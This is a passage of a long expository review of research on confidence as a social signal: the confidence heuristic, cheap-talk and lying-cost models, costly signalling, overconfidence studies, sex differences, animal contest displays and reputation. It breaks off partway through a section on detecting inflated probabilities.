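In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen proposed that partners use a rule of thumb, the "confidence heuristic", to decide whose opinion to follow. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), the heuristic assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, which depends on how good their evidence is. It also assumes that people find others more persuasive the more confidently they speak. Thomas and McFadyen proved that two people who follow this rule reliably reach the best joint choice if they share a goal and one knows more than the other.

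Suppose two people must each pick one of two answers. They each get 40p if both are right, 20p if both are wrong, and nothing if they disagree. One person's evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other's only 55%.

- If each follows their own evidence, they often disagree and average about 21p.
- If both follow the less informed partner, they average 31p.
- If both follow the better informed partner, they average 38p.

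The less informed partner could get his way by claiming to be certain, but his average pay would fall from 38p to 31p. The better informed partner would lose just as much by sounding unsure. Neither gains by misreporting his confidence, so each can believe the other.

The partners don't have to be calibrated for this to work. If both overstate their confidence by 10 points, the better-informed one still sounds surer. But if one says "certain" where the other would say "fairly sure", they may follow the wrong person even though both are honest.

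Thomas and McFadyen thought the heuristic mattered most when people can't pass on the evidence itself. Pulford and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which reasons are hard to put into words. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students imagined that two witnesses had each helped to create a likeness of a criminal. Each student saw only one of the likenesses, and both looked at the same nine photographs. On the test trials, one likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none of them closely. The students talked for up to two minutes, then wrote down their choices separately and rated how sure they were. The payoffs were the same as in the example above. Each student had the good likeness on eight trials and the poor one on another eight. Seven more trials, with equally good or equally poor likenesses, disguised the pattern.

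In the second experiment, 41 pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. They didn't know that their targets differed slightly, which gave one person an easy comparison and the other almost no basis for choosing. The third experiment used the same task with 39 pairs. Some talked face to face, while others sent text messages from separate rooms. The researchers had also tested the materials on people working alone to find out what they would choose without a partner.

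| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, by talk or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when alone, strong evidence | 73% | 91% | Same shapes |
| Right answer when alone, weak evidence | 7% | 53% | Same shapes |
| Pair agreed on the right answer | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Pair agreed on a wrong answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Pair disagreed | 7% | 6% | 6% |

With shapes, pairs did almost as well as the better informed partner would have done alone. If they had adopted a randomly chosen partner's answer, they would have been right about 72% of the time. With faces, pairs fell further short of the better informed partner, and partners with good evidence were sometimes talked out of a correct answer. Pulford and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to long discussions of ears and hairstyles, which left less time for partners to say how sure they were.

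In the second experiment, students with strong evidence also rated themselves more confident, at 84 out of 100 compared with 68 for students with weak evidence. The students gave these ratings after talking, when most of those with weak evidence had already adopted their partner's answer, so the original gap was probably wider. A more serious limitation is that the researchers varied the evidence, not the confidence, so a student with a good likeness could have offered better reasons as well as sounding more confident. Better reasons are a less likely explanation for the results with the shapes, where many pairs said little more than the letter of the shape they preferred.

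The researchers had expected face-to-face pairs to do better, because text messages leave out tone of voice and facial expression. They found no significant difference, although with only 39 pairs they could have missed a modest one. In both settings, the student with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who more often made the first suggestion also persuaded their partners more often. Pairs who texted seldom discussed how sure they were. Partners may therefore have relied more on who answered first than on statements such as "I am 90% sure".

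Anyone can also answer first without giving anything up. When their evidence was weak, students with more dominant personalities persuaded their partners more often, so the heuristic can mislead people even when they share a goal.

### A speaker who wants a little more

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much cheap talk can convey when speaker and listener want slightly different things. Suppose only an adviser knows how likely a project is to succeed, and her confidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her client decides how much to invest and would do best to act on her true confidence. She would like him to act as if it were 0.1 higher, perhaps because she earns a commission. Each loses the square of the distance between his action and the one that person would prefer.

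An adviser here won't keep reporting her exact confidence honestly, because she wants the client to believe a number 0.1 higher. If her private confidence were 0.6 and he believed every number, she would say 0.7. If he learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.8. Whatever discount he applied, she would add it back, plus another 0.1.

But two vague words can work. Suppose the adviser says "low" when her confidence is below some cutoff t and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the client knows only that her confidence lies between 0 and t, so he acts on the average, t/2. On hearing "high", he acts on (1 + t)/2. An adviser exactly at the cutoff has to find the two words equally good, because otherwise advisers near the cutoff would switch words. She wants him to act on t + 0.1, so that number has to lie halfway between his two responses:

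t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (1 + 2t)/4

This gives t = 0.3. The client reads "low" as 0.15 and "high" as 0.65, and an adviser at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is halfway between them. An adviser at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she says "low". One at 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "high". The client can't do better by reading the words differently.

The client isn't fooled on average, but he treats an adviser whose confidence is 0.35 the same as one whose confidence is 0.95. The surer adviser would like to set herself apart, and a third word might seem to let her do so.

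Suppose advisers above 0.8 start to say "very high", and the client reads this as 0.9. He now reads "high" as 0.55, the average of 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between the two readings is 0.725, so advisers who want the client's estimate to be above that will say "very high". These are the advisers whose private confidence is above 0.625. As the client adjusts, even less confident advisers switch to "very high". The client also starts to read "high" as a lower number, so advisers who used to say "low" move up to it. If this continues, nobody says "low" any more. "High" ends up meaning below 0.3 and "very high" above it, so the client can still distinguish only two levels of confidence.

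The same reasoning about cutoffs applies to any number of words. An adviser at a boundary must be indifferent between the words on either side, so each range of confidence must be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what she wants and the truth. With a gap of 0.1, each range must be 0.4 wider than the last. Only two ranges fit between 0 and 1, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7, because if there were three, the upper two would be at least 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than 1.

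| Gap between what the adviser wants and the truth | Most meanings that cheap talk can convey | Reduction in the client's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

All information disappears at a gap of 0.25 because even an adviser with no confidence in the project then has no reason to admit it. With a gap of 0.3, for example, she would like the client to act on 0.3. If she admits that her confidence is zero, he acts on 0, which is 0.3 away from what she wants. If he takes her for an average adviser, he acts on 0.5, which is only 0.2 away. She would therefore rather pass for average, so no term for low confidence can stay in use.

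The adviser's temptation to exaggerate hurts her. With a gap of 0.1 and two words, her average loss is about 0.04. If she could bind herself to report her exact confidence, her loss would be 0.01 and the client's would be zero. She would therefore gain from anything that made exaggeration unattractive, such as punishment, a reputation to protect or a signal too burdensome for unsure advisers to send.

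Even two words are not guaranteed to carry information. If the client ignores the adviser and always acts on 0.5, she has no reason to match her words to her confidence. If her words are unrelated to her confidence, he is right to ignore them. This uninformative babble is an equilibrium however closely their interests agree.

*Communication and Common Interest* (2013) shows how far these conclusions apply to other situations. The researchers generated random games with three equally likely states of the world, in which a receiver chose among three actions after hearing from a sender. They varied how much the two players agreed about which actions were better, and generated 1,500 games at each level of agreement. The more the players agreed, the more often a game had at least one equilibrium in which messages carried information, though a few games had one even when the players agreed very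 little. Every game also had an equilibrium in which messages carried no information.

### Deterring rivals and luring them in

A rival may want to seem stronger than she is, or weaker, depending on what she wants the other side to do. For *Self-confidence and strategic behavior*, published in 2018, Gary Charness, Aldo Rustichini and Jeroen van de Ven tested both cases with 464 people in Amsterdam. In groups of four, participants answered 15 questions from an intelligence test and then stated their chance of being in the top two. The experimenters made half of them senders and half receivers, and matched each sender with a receiver for a possible contest that the higher scorer would win. Before stating their confidence, participants learned which of these rules applied:

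- In the baseline, the receiver did not see the sender's number, and the two had to compete for €10.
- In a second version, the receiver saw the number, but they still had to compete.
- In the deterrence version, the receiver saw the number and could then decline to compete, in return for €3.50 in some sessions and €5.50 in others. The sender got €10 if the receiver stayed out, so she wanted to scare him off.
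- In the luring version, the sender got €25 for winning the contest and €15 for losing it, but only €10 if the receiver stayed out, so she wanted him to compete.

Participants could also earn up to €10 for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, so their reports were not quite cheap talk. But a participant who overstated her private confidence by 10 percentage points lowered her expected accuracy payment by only 10 cents.

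Men stated an average confidence of 65% in the baseline. Male senders averaged 68% when a receiver would see the number but had to compete anyway, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged 73% when they wanted to deter the receiver from competing and 53% when they wanted to lure him into it. Women averaged about 61% in the baseline. Female senders did not significantly raise their numbers to deter a rival, but they lowered them to 51% to lure one, a drop that on its own falls just short of statistical significance. After adjusting for test scores, Charness and colleagues estimated that male and female senders both lowered their numbers by about 15 points to lure a rival, while only men raised theirs to deter one, by about 10 points.

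Receivers seem to have acted on the confidence that senders reported. In deterrence sessions where staying out paid €5.50, 23 of 25 receivers competed if their own stated confidence was at least as high as the sender's, compared with 4 of 23 if it was lower. In the luring version, the figures were 28 of 32 and 5 of 16. When staying out paid only €3.50, 28 of 30 receivers competed, so senders had little chance of deterring anyone.

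If misreporting carried no penalty and everyone cared only about money, receivers in the deterrence version should have ignored the numbers, because every sender there wanted her rival to stay out, whether she was strong or weak. Instead, receivers took the numbers roughly at face value. This was less naive than it sounds, because senders distorted their reports less than their incentives called for. Charness and colleagues calculate that a sender with a private confidence of 60% should have said 80% to deter a trusting receiver and 20% to lure one. They expected an average shift of about 20 points up or 45 points down, well beyond what senders actually did.

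The luring results are better evidence of strategy than the deterrence results. In the deterrence version, male receivers also stated high confidence, averaging 76%, although no other player would see their numbers. In the luring version, only senders lowered their numbers. Charness and colleagues suggest that men inflate their confidence out of habit in situations that feel competitive, whereas luring is unfamiliar enough to require thought. The prospect of a voluntary contest may instead have made men privately more confident. Men in the deterrence version competed twice as often as women, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for stated confidence. If the men had only been boasting, they should have competed less often than women who stated the same number.

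A successful bluff may also change what the bluffer believes. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* found that overconfidence persisted when players could gain by overstating their ability to scare off competitors, but disappeared when they could not. One reason was that players who won because nobody challenged them became more confident, as if they had beaten a real opponent.

These findings also complicate the study of private confidence, because researchers usually have to ask people how sure they are. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* found that advisers used confidence reports strategically to persuade, and warned researchers to phrase such questions carefully.

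### More honesty than money explains

People also share more than they would if they cared only about money. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) repeated the shape task with payoffs that rewarded deception. If both partners chose the right shape, each stood to win £30. If only one did, that person stood to win £60 and the other £10 or nothing. A partner with strong evidence therefore always gained if the other was wrong.

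Across 1,296 trials, students with strong evidence suggested the right answer first 63% of the time. They opened with a lie 6% of the time, and in the other 31% they let their partner suggest an answer first. The researchers count this waiting as deceptive because it makes a well-informed person look unsure. But in most of these cases the student then gave the right answer, and students who did this averaged £36.70, hardly more than the £36.00 averaged by those who were honest from the start. Students who opened with a lie and stuck to it averaged £54.20.

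Students with weak evidence wrote down the right answer on 74% of trials, compared with 53% for people working alone with equally weak evidence. Pairs with a shared goal had agreed on the right answer 86% of the time. So a good deal of information still got through, although about a fifth of honest first suggestions failed to persuade the partner.

The stakes were too low to show how people behave when lying pays well. The researchers paid only two of the 110 participants, each for one decision out of 24. Fooling a partner on any one trial was therefore worth about 2p on average, and many people might give that up to avoid lying.

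### How could such a language begin?

Equilibrium analysis identifies conventions that people would keep once they had them, but it doesn't show how they would arrive at one. In the adviser's case, "low" and "high" could swap meanings and work just as well. One person also can't escape from babble alone, because a speaker gains nothing by choosing her words carefully while listeners ignore her, and a listener gains nothing by paying attention while speakers talk at random.

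Selection by payoff may offer a way out of babbling. Suppose everyone babbles, and people take turns as adviser and client with a gap of 0.1. A few newcomers start using two new words, one for private confidence below 0.3 and one for confidence above it. Like everyone else, they ignore all the old words. They do exactly as well as the babblers when they meet babblers, but their average loss is about 0.036 instead of 0.088 when they meet each other. Babble is therefore not evolutionarily stable by Maynard Smith's definition.

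This argument still depends on strong assumptions. The newcomers must agree on a code before they have ever used it, and they need words that babblers don't already use, or they would mistake babble for real messages. They also have to meet each other often enough to benefit.

The experiments can't fill this gap, because the participants already had a shared language and settled habits of using it. Thomas and McFadyen treat honest reporting among partners as a social norm. Pulford and colleagues think it might instead be automatic or even instinctive. Either way, they consider it essential, because the confidence heuristic works only if most people report honestly.

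## Can confidence be believed because overconfidence is costly?

Overconfidence can make self-belief informative if it harms people of low ability more than people of high ability. More able people can then think more highly of themselves, and listeners can rank people by their confidence even though everyone exaggerates. Simple models support this logic. The evidence that human overconfidence works this way is weaker, because claims that carry no penalty for the speaker also sway listeners, and few findings address whether overconfidence harms more able people less.

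### Why expense alone is not enough

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described how a degree could reveal ability even if students learned nothing useful. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Getting a degree takes effort, which is worthwhile to an able worker for more than 0.5 in extra pay, but to a less able one only for more than 1.5. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, only able workers get degrees, so employers are right to pay graduates more.

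The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals in 1975. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder to escape predators, so only a healthy bird can carry a large one and survive.

In both cases, a display is informative only if the same display costs the able less than it costs others, or benefits them more. If the degree cost everyone 0.5, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone 1.5, nobody would, so employers would learn nothing either way. Biologists still dispute how many animal signals fit Zahavi's account, and Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2019 that the field should abandon it.

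Overconfidence can also spoil a costly signal. Santos-Pinto extends Spence's model to include workers who wrongly think studying is easy for them. With the numbers above, such a worker gets the degree and regrets it. If one in four graduates is like this, graduates are worth only 1.75 on average. Overconfidence can be the signal only if it varies with ability.

### Inflation that fools no one

A small model shows how a display can be both exaggerated and informative. A speaker has ability a and displays ability d. She gains whatever ability listeners infer, and pays a penalty that grows with the square of her exaggeration:

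payoff = inferred ability − (g/2)(d − a)²

A higher g means a steeper penalty. Suppose listeners subtract some fixed amount from every display. If the speaker raises d slightly, the ability they infer rises by the same amount, while her penalty rises by g(d − a) times that amount. She therefore stops when g(d − a) = 1, which means that

d = a + 1/g

How much listeners subtract doesn't affect how much a speaker inflates her confidence, so everyone inflates by 1/g. Listeners then judge speakers correctly only if they subtract that same amount.

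With g = 5, everyone inflates by 0.2. These are the options for a speaker whose ability is 0.6:

| Displayed ability | Ability listeners infer | Penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the speaker is honest, listeners underrate her by 0.2 because they assume that she is exaggerating like everyone else. So she exaggerates too, and loses 0.1 to be judged correctly. The model meets the costly-signalling condition because another speaker, with an ability of 0.4, would lose 0.4 by displaying the same 0.8, four times as much as she does.

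Everyone would be better off if all speakers were honest and listeners believed them, but then each speaker would gain by exaggerating. A steeper penalty reduces the loss. Each speaker loses 1/(2g), where g is the steepness of the penalty, so doubling g from 5 to 10 halves both the exaggeration and the loss.

Kartik (2008) analyses a more general version in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* and also finds that speakers inflate their claims and listeners discount them. The penalty for exaggerating could come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. For example, an analyst faces a steeper penalty for hyping a stock if her pay depends more on the accuracy of her forecasts.

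Credulous listeners can have the same effect as a penalty. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) consider an analyst who wants investors, on average, to overvalue a stock. Suppose she wants them to overvalue it by 10, and a quarter of them believe whatever she says. She adds 40 to her true estimate. The credulous quarter overvalue the stock by 40, the rest subtract 40 and value it correctly, and the average is 10 too high. If she added 44 while the rest still subtracted 40, the average would be 14 too high, more than she wants. Her inflated reports therefore remain fully informative to investors who know to subtract 40, though they mislead the credulous ones.

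De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran an experiment in which senders could talk for free or give up money to make their messages more credible. Senders preferred to talk for free. Free talk tended to break down only when their interests diverged further from the receivers', and senders with high values to report then began to give up money. Kartik's model, in which lying itself makes the sender worse off, fitted the results best.

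### When the scale has a top

Probabilities stop at 100%, and most rating scales also have a maximum. Kartik proves that with such a limit, listeners can't distinguish all levels of ability if the most able speaker minimizes the penalty by being honest. This holds no matter how large the penalty for exaggerating is.

Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, displays can't exceed 1 and g is still 5. A speaker with an ability of 0.8 would display 1, so abler speakers couldn't stand out by displaying more. Some less able speakers also display 1 to be grouped with the best. Everyone above about 0.68 therefore displays 1, and listeners judge them all to be 0.84, the group's average. A speaker at the cutoff can display 0.88 and be judged correctly, or display 1 and incur a larger penalty. Both are worth about 0.58 to her. The ablest speaker displays her true ability, and listeners underrate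 her by 0.16.

With g = 20, only the top 8% are indistinguishable. At g = 1 or below, everyone displays 1 and listeners learn nothing.

The bottom of the scale also limits inflation. Listeners can't rate the least able speaker below her true ability, so she has no reason to accept a penalty for a small exaggeration that they would see through. Inflation therefore starts at zero and grows with ability, reaching 0.18 at an ability of 0.28 when g = 5. The formula 1/g for inflation is exact only if the scale has no top or bottom.

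### Self-belief as a peacock's tail

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Chris Dawson and David de Meza apply the costly-signalling condition to private confidence. They think that Trivers's theory, in which believing an exaggeration makes it more convincing, gives listeners who know that self-deception is common no obvious reason to trust sincere people. Dawson and de Meza answer that high self-belief leads to bad decisions, which do less harm to people with more ability.

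Dawson and de Meza illustrate this in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* with two drivers who both rate themselves ten out of ten. One is a novice, who is very likely to crash, and the other is nearly an expert, who is much less likely to. Dawson and de Meza also argue that able people gain more from confidence, because confidence gets people opportunities but ability determines what they make of them.

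Self-belief then rises with ability, so it remains informative even though everyone is overconfident. In the small model, d now represents private confidence instead of a claim, and the penalty is the harm from acting on that confidence. De Meza says in a University of Bath summary of the study that people discount one another's self-belief in the same way, so anyone who isn't overconfident gets less credit than she deserves.

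The driver example is persuasive partly because both drivers face the same stakes, whereas in many careers the stakes differ. An able surgeon who overrates herself may take on operations that nobody would let a novice attempt, and so do more harm. The theory requires the harm from a given level of self-belief to fall with ability even when abler people take on harder tasks.

Dawson and de Meza also claim that people do better with both overconfidence and loss aversion than with neither. The small model supports this for one person acting alone, whose payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 if she became accurate while others stayed overconfident, but not for everyone together. If listeners ignored all displays, they would treat everyone as average, and speakers would be 0.1 better off on average because nobody would lose payoff by inflating their displays. For the whole population to gain, information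 about ability has to create value, for example by getting the best people into the most demanding jobs. That could happen if, as Dawson and de Meza assume, the able gain more from opportunities.

### Are the least able the most overconfident?

The theory seems to conflict with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test overrate their performance most. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported the effect in 1999, using tests of humour, grammar and logic. They argued that unskilled people lack the knowledge to recognise their own mistakes.

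Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone taking a ten-question test has the same ability and correctly expects to get 6 right. Some are lucky with the questions and get 8, while others are unlucky and get 4. The low scorers seem to have overrated themselves by 2 and the high scorers to have underrated themselves by as much, although nobody misjudged their ability. This is regression to the mean. People with extreme scores tend to have had extreme luck, which they couldn't predict.

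Sorting people by their predictions instead removes this problem but can create the opposite one. If everyone scores 6 but people guess 4, 6 or 8 at random, those who guessed 8 will look the most overconfident. Dawson and de Meza therefore used a method designed to treat randomness in scores and predictions equally, applying it to data from several thousand people in a large replication of the Dunning-Kruger experiments. People with high expectations performed better, which is necessary for self-belief to be informative, but they were also more overconfident. The researchers conclude in another University of Bath summary that the most able tend to be the most overconfident.

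This fits the signalling theory, because able people have more to gain from inflating their self-belief. But the data show only how people estimated their own test results, not what impression those estimates made on others. The same pattern could arise for reasons unrelated to signalling.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about low performers. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each. They modelled people as estimating their scores by combining their prior expectations with their sense of which answers were right. In this model, low scorers overestimate themselves even if everyone is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because their expectations pull their estimates towards the middle. However, the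 model fitted the data better when low scorers were assumed to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Both findings could be partly right. Low performers may be worse at judging particular answers without having the most inflated view of themselves overall. Jansen and colleagues also used test scores as their closest approximation to ability, so luck may still have affected their results. But simulations quoted in *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* suggest that people's estimates of their own skill are too close to the average, even after researchers remove the misleading patterns. The least skilled would then overrate themselves more than the most skilled do, contrary to Dawson and de Meza's result.

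A further difficulty is Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves too low on hard quizzes. It isn't obvious why they would if they inflated their self-belief to impress others.

### Would caution cancel the cost?

Loss aversion creates a problem for the theory. If giving extra weight to losses stopped people from acting on their inflated beliefs, high self-belief would do no harm, so people of any ability could hold it. Dawson and de Meza give two reasons why this doesn't happen. First, the mind can't manage the different amount of caution needed to cancel the harm exactly in every situation, from courtship to trading. Second, people display their confidence but have no reason to advertise their caution. The second reason explains why caution doesn't spoil the impression that confidence makes, but not why confidence remains harmful.

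The small model gives another reason to think the loss would persist. Suppose that with g = 5, caution makes everyone act as if their self-belief were 0.1 lower than it is. At first, people who overrate themselves by 0.2 make decisions that are only 0.1 too bold, and their loss falls from 0.1 to 0.025. But extra self-belief now reduces their payoff less, so people inflate it further, until they overrate themselves by 0.3 and their decisions are again 0.2 too bold. Listeners now subtract 0.3, and everyone loses 0.1 as before.

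Caution of this kind therefore doesn't destroy the signal, but it limits the damage only for a while. On a scale that stops at 1, it also makes ability harder to judge, because the share of people at the top of the scale rises from 32% to about 46%. Dawson and de Meza claim that hidden caution brings a lasting benefit. For that to be true, either something must keep self-belief from rising to match the caution, or the caution must mainly prevent the worst disasters.

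An earlier study by de Meza and Dawson supports the claim that biased beliefs still do harm in practice. People with the most optimistic expectations had 13.5% lower long-run well-being, and those with the most pessimistic had 21.8% lower. De Meza and Dawson suggest that bad decisions and disappointment may both contribute. But these figures don't show that false optimism harms able people less, which the theory requires.

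Loss aversion may be less common than the theory assumes. *The attention–aversion gap* (Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues) and *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) both describe growing evidence against treating it as a basic feature of human psychology. If they are right, Dawson and de Meza have less loss aversion to explain, though self-belief could still work as a signal.

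### Do listeners respond to belief or to talk?

Private confidence can be a costly signal only if listeners can detect it. If they hear only words, anyone can claim to be certain and still make cautious decisions.

In the interview experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, listeners responded about equally to sincere confidence and to bluffing. Someone who bluffs can therefore get roughly half the benefit without holding a false belief or suffering from the decisions it would lead to. This weakens confidence as a signal, but sincere speakers still have an advantage.

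Many studies can't separate biased beliefs from strategic lies. In *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) found that personality traits strongly affected how people rated their own ability relative to others, in a way consistent with a desire to impress. They acknowledge that people may have held biased beliefs, lied strategically or done both. Only biased beliefs would lead to the bad decisions that Dawson and de Meza's theory requires.

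A signal that evolution has built into people should also be fairly stable. Consistent with this, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found a general tendency towards overconfidence that differs between people and persists over long periods. But these differences also make confidence harder to interpret. If one person habitually inflates their confidence by 0.3 and another by 0.1, listeners who subtract 0.2 from both will overrate the first and underrate the second.

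### Are men more overconfident because of sexual selection?

Dawson also uses the theory to explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. He argues that men historically chose partners largely by visible signs of fertility, while women looked for status, commitment and the ability to acquire resources. These qualities are harder to see, so men had more need to signal them. *The cocksure conundrum* (Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel, 2022) also attributes greater male overconfidence to sexual selection.

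The evidence for the difference is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. *What If Women Aren't Less Confident Than Men, Just More Correct?* (Stillman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people bet small sums on their answers to an intelligence test. They could stake everything on one answer or spread their bets if they were unsure. Men tended to bet heavily even when they were wrong, while women had a better sense of how sure they should be. Betting gives people a reason to act on their private confidence, so the result is unlikely to come only from men talking more boldly.

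However, the gap isn't always large. In the Amsterdam contest experiment, men stated only slightly more confidence than women when no rival would see their numbers. Upbringing or workplace rewards could also produce such a gap. To test the evolutionary explanation, researchers would have to check, for example, whether men's overconfidence is greatest for hidden qualities that women value in a partner, and whether it appears across very different societies.

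If one group is more overconfident than another, whatever the cause, confidence becomes a less reliable guide to ability. Suppose men overstate their ability by 0.3 and women by 0.1, and an employer subtracts 0.2 from everyone's reported ability. A man with an ability of 0.55 will then seem better than a woman with an ability of 0.7. Similarly, in the model of promotion in *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025), overconfident workers try harder, win more promotions and earn more, but the overconfident workers who are promoted have lower expected ability than other promoted workers.

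### Honest and dishonest displays in animal contests

Animals also exaggerate their strength. Many land vertebrates raise their fur or feathers to look bigger in a confrontation, and some male fiddler crabs replace a lost claw with a lighter one that looks much the same but is a worse weapon.

Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, model how such displays evolve. Two males compete for a female, first displaying from a distance, then making physical contact and finally fighting. The contest moves to the next stage only if both want it to. Contact has a small cost, and the loser of a fight pays a larger one. The researchers compare two kinds of display, using B for body size and S for the size of the display:

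| Kind of display | Apparent fighting ability | Real fighting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, such as antlers used in fights | (1 + S) × B | (1 + S) × B |
| Dishonest, such as raised fur | (1 + S) × B | B |

At the display stage, each male compares his own apparent ability with his rival's. If every male has a dishonest display with S = 0.5, each looks 1.5 times as strong as he is, so the exaggeration cancels out and the larger male still looks stronger. But a male with no display would be at a disadvantage. With the model's standard sensitivity to differences in strength and no general bias towards or away from contact, a rival of the same size would seek contact 55% of the time instead of 50%, while he would seek it only 45% of the time. As in the model of inflation and discounting, everyone bears the burden of a display that deceives almost no one.

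Both kinds of display evolved well beyond the size that would be best without contests. Honest displays grew larger because they also help to win fights. Males were about equally willing to escalate in both cases.

Dishonest displays were largest when most contests ended at the display stage. When losing a fight does little harm, contact always leads to a fight, and as the harm rises, males become warier of contact and bluffing becomes more useful. If the harm rises further, males are less willing to fight even after contact. Contact then becomes a safer way to test a rival's real strength, so males seek it more often and bluffing becomes less useful.

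The dishonest display doesn't meet the costly-signalling condition, because it is no less of a burden for strong males than for weak ones. Rivals still respond to it because they see size and display together and can't discount one without losing information about the other. A display may influence rivals even if it is only weakly linked to real strength. Blanchard's cricket frogs judge rivals by the pitch of their calls, although pitch is a rather poor guide to fighting ability. People may likewise heed confident talk because it comes mixed with real signs of competence, whether or not overconfidence harms able people less than others.

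The model may overstate how well bluffing works, because it fixes how strongly males respond to differences in apparent strength. Dashtbali and colleagues note that if displays became unreliable enough, real animals might evolve to ignore them. The researchers also assume that honest and dishonest displays require equal investment, whereas bluffing may often require less than growing a weapon.

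## How could reputation and honesty norms keep confidence reports honest?

Reputation can keep confidence reports honest if listeners catch inflated ones often enough and the speaker has enough to lose in future. Honest speakers then lose little or nothing, because the penalty falls mainly on those who exaggerate. The main difficulties are that inflated probabilities take a long time to expose and that somebody has to check the reports.

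### Only the deceiver has to pay

A peacock's tail honestly advertises his good health, but it also burdens him. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) show that honesty doesn't require such a burden, even between individuals whose interests conflict. In their simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it claims more. Every animal gains by looking better, so each claims exactly its true quality and none is harmed by its signal.

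Milder penalties also work if they rise steeply enough just above the truth. In the earlier model of inflation and discounting, the penalty grew with the square of the exaggeration, so a tiny exaggeration drew almost no penalty and everyone exaggerated. If a speaker instead loses 2 for each unit of exaggeration and still gains 1 for each unit of ability that listeners credit her with, even the smallest exaggeration loses her more than it gains her. She therefore tells the truth and incurs no penalty.

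The audience can impose such penalties. Some male sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. A large bib takes hardly any resources to grow, but other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability. They can test a bib by coming closer or, at worst, starting a fight. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows up only later, in his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will take few resources to produce where interests coincide or receivers can check the claim, and many resources elsewhere. They acknowledge that the sparrow example is contentious.

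Audience penalties suit language particularly well because they can apply to a whole statement rather than to individual words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a relative for food with the words "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If the penalty for saying "two" were large enough to stop him asking for a second goat he didn't need, it would be too large for him to ask for two apples. Similarly, a fixed penalty for saying "90% sure" would be too small to deter a surgeon from exaggerating and too large for someone guessing whether a shop is open. A listener can instead make the penalty depend on what was at stake.

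### When is a reputation worth protecting?

A speaker with a reputation has to weigh what she gains by overstating her confidence today against what she may lose later. Suppose she advises the same client every week. His trust is worth 0.5 a week to her, and overstating her confidence brings an extra 1 this week. If he catches her, he never trusts her again.

Let d be the weight she puts on next week relative to this one. It is below 1 because she may be impatient, or because the relationship may end. Future trust is then worth

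0.5 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 0.5 × d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. She risks this amount only to the extent that the client might catch her, so honesty holds when

one-time gain ≤ chance of detection × weekly value of trust × d/(1 − d)

If the client catches 20% of inflated claims, her expected loss is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. That is less than the gain of 1, so she inflates. If he catches 30%, her expected loss is 1.35 and she stays honest. The threshold is 1/4.5, or about 22%, and it is the same for a speaker who plans to inflate every week until she is caught.

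A shorter memory or a shorter relationship makes honesty harder to sustain. If the client forgives her after ten weeks, she has only 2.9 to lose, and he must catch 34% of inflated claims to keep her honest. If d is 0.5, perhaps because half of all clients leave each week, she has only 0.5 to lose and would inflate her claims even if she were certain to be caught.

Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, similarly use repeated interaction to show that honest signals can evolve between individuals with conflicting interests, even when the signals take little effort to produce. But as Rich and Zollman (2015) point out in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, models of this kind usually assume that the receiver later finds out whether each signal was true. This is a strong assumption for statements of confidence.

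### Catching an inflated probability

A single mistake doesn't prove that someone who said "90%" was exaggerating, because a calibrated speaker is wrong on one in ten such claims. Suppose a client initially thinks that an adviser who keeps saying "90%" is equally likely to be calibrated or to be right only 70% of the time.

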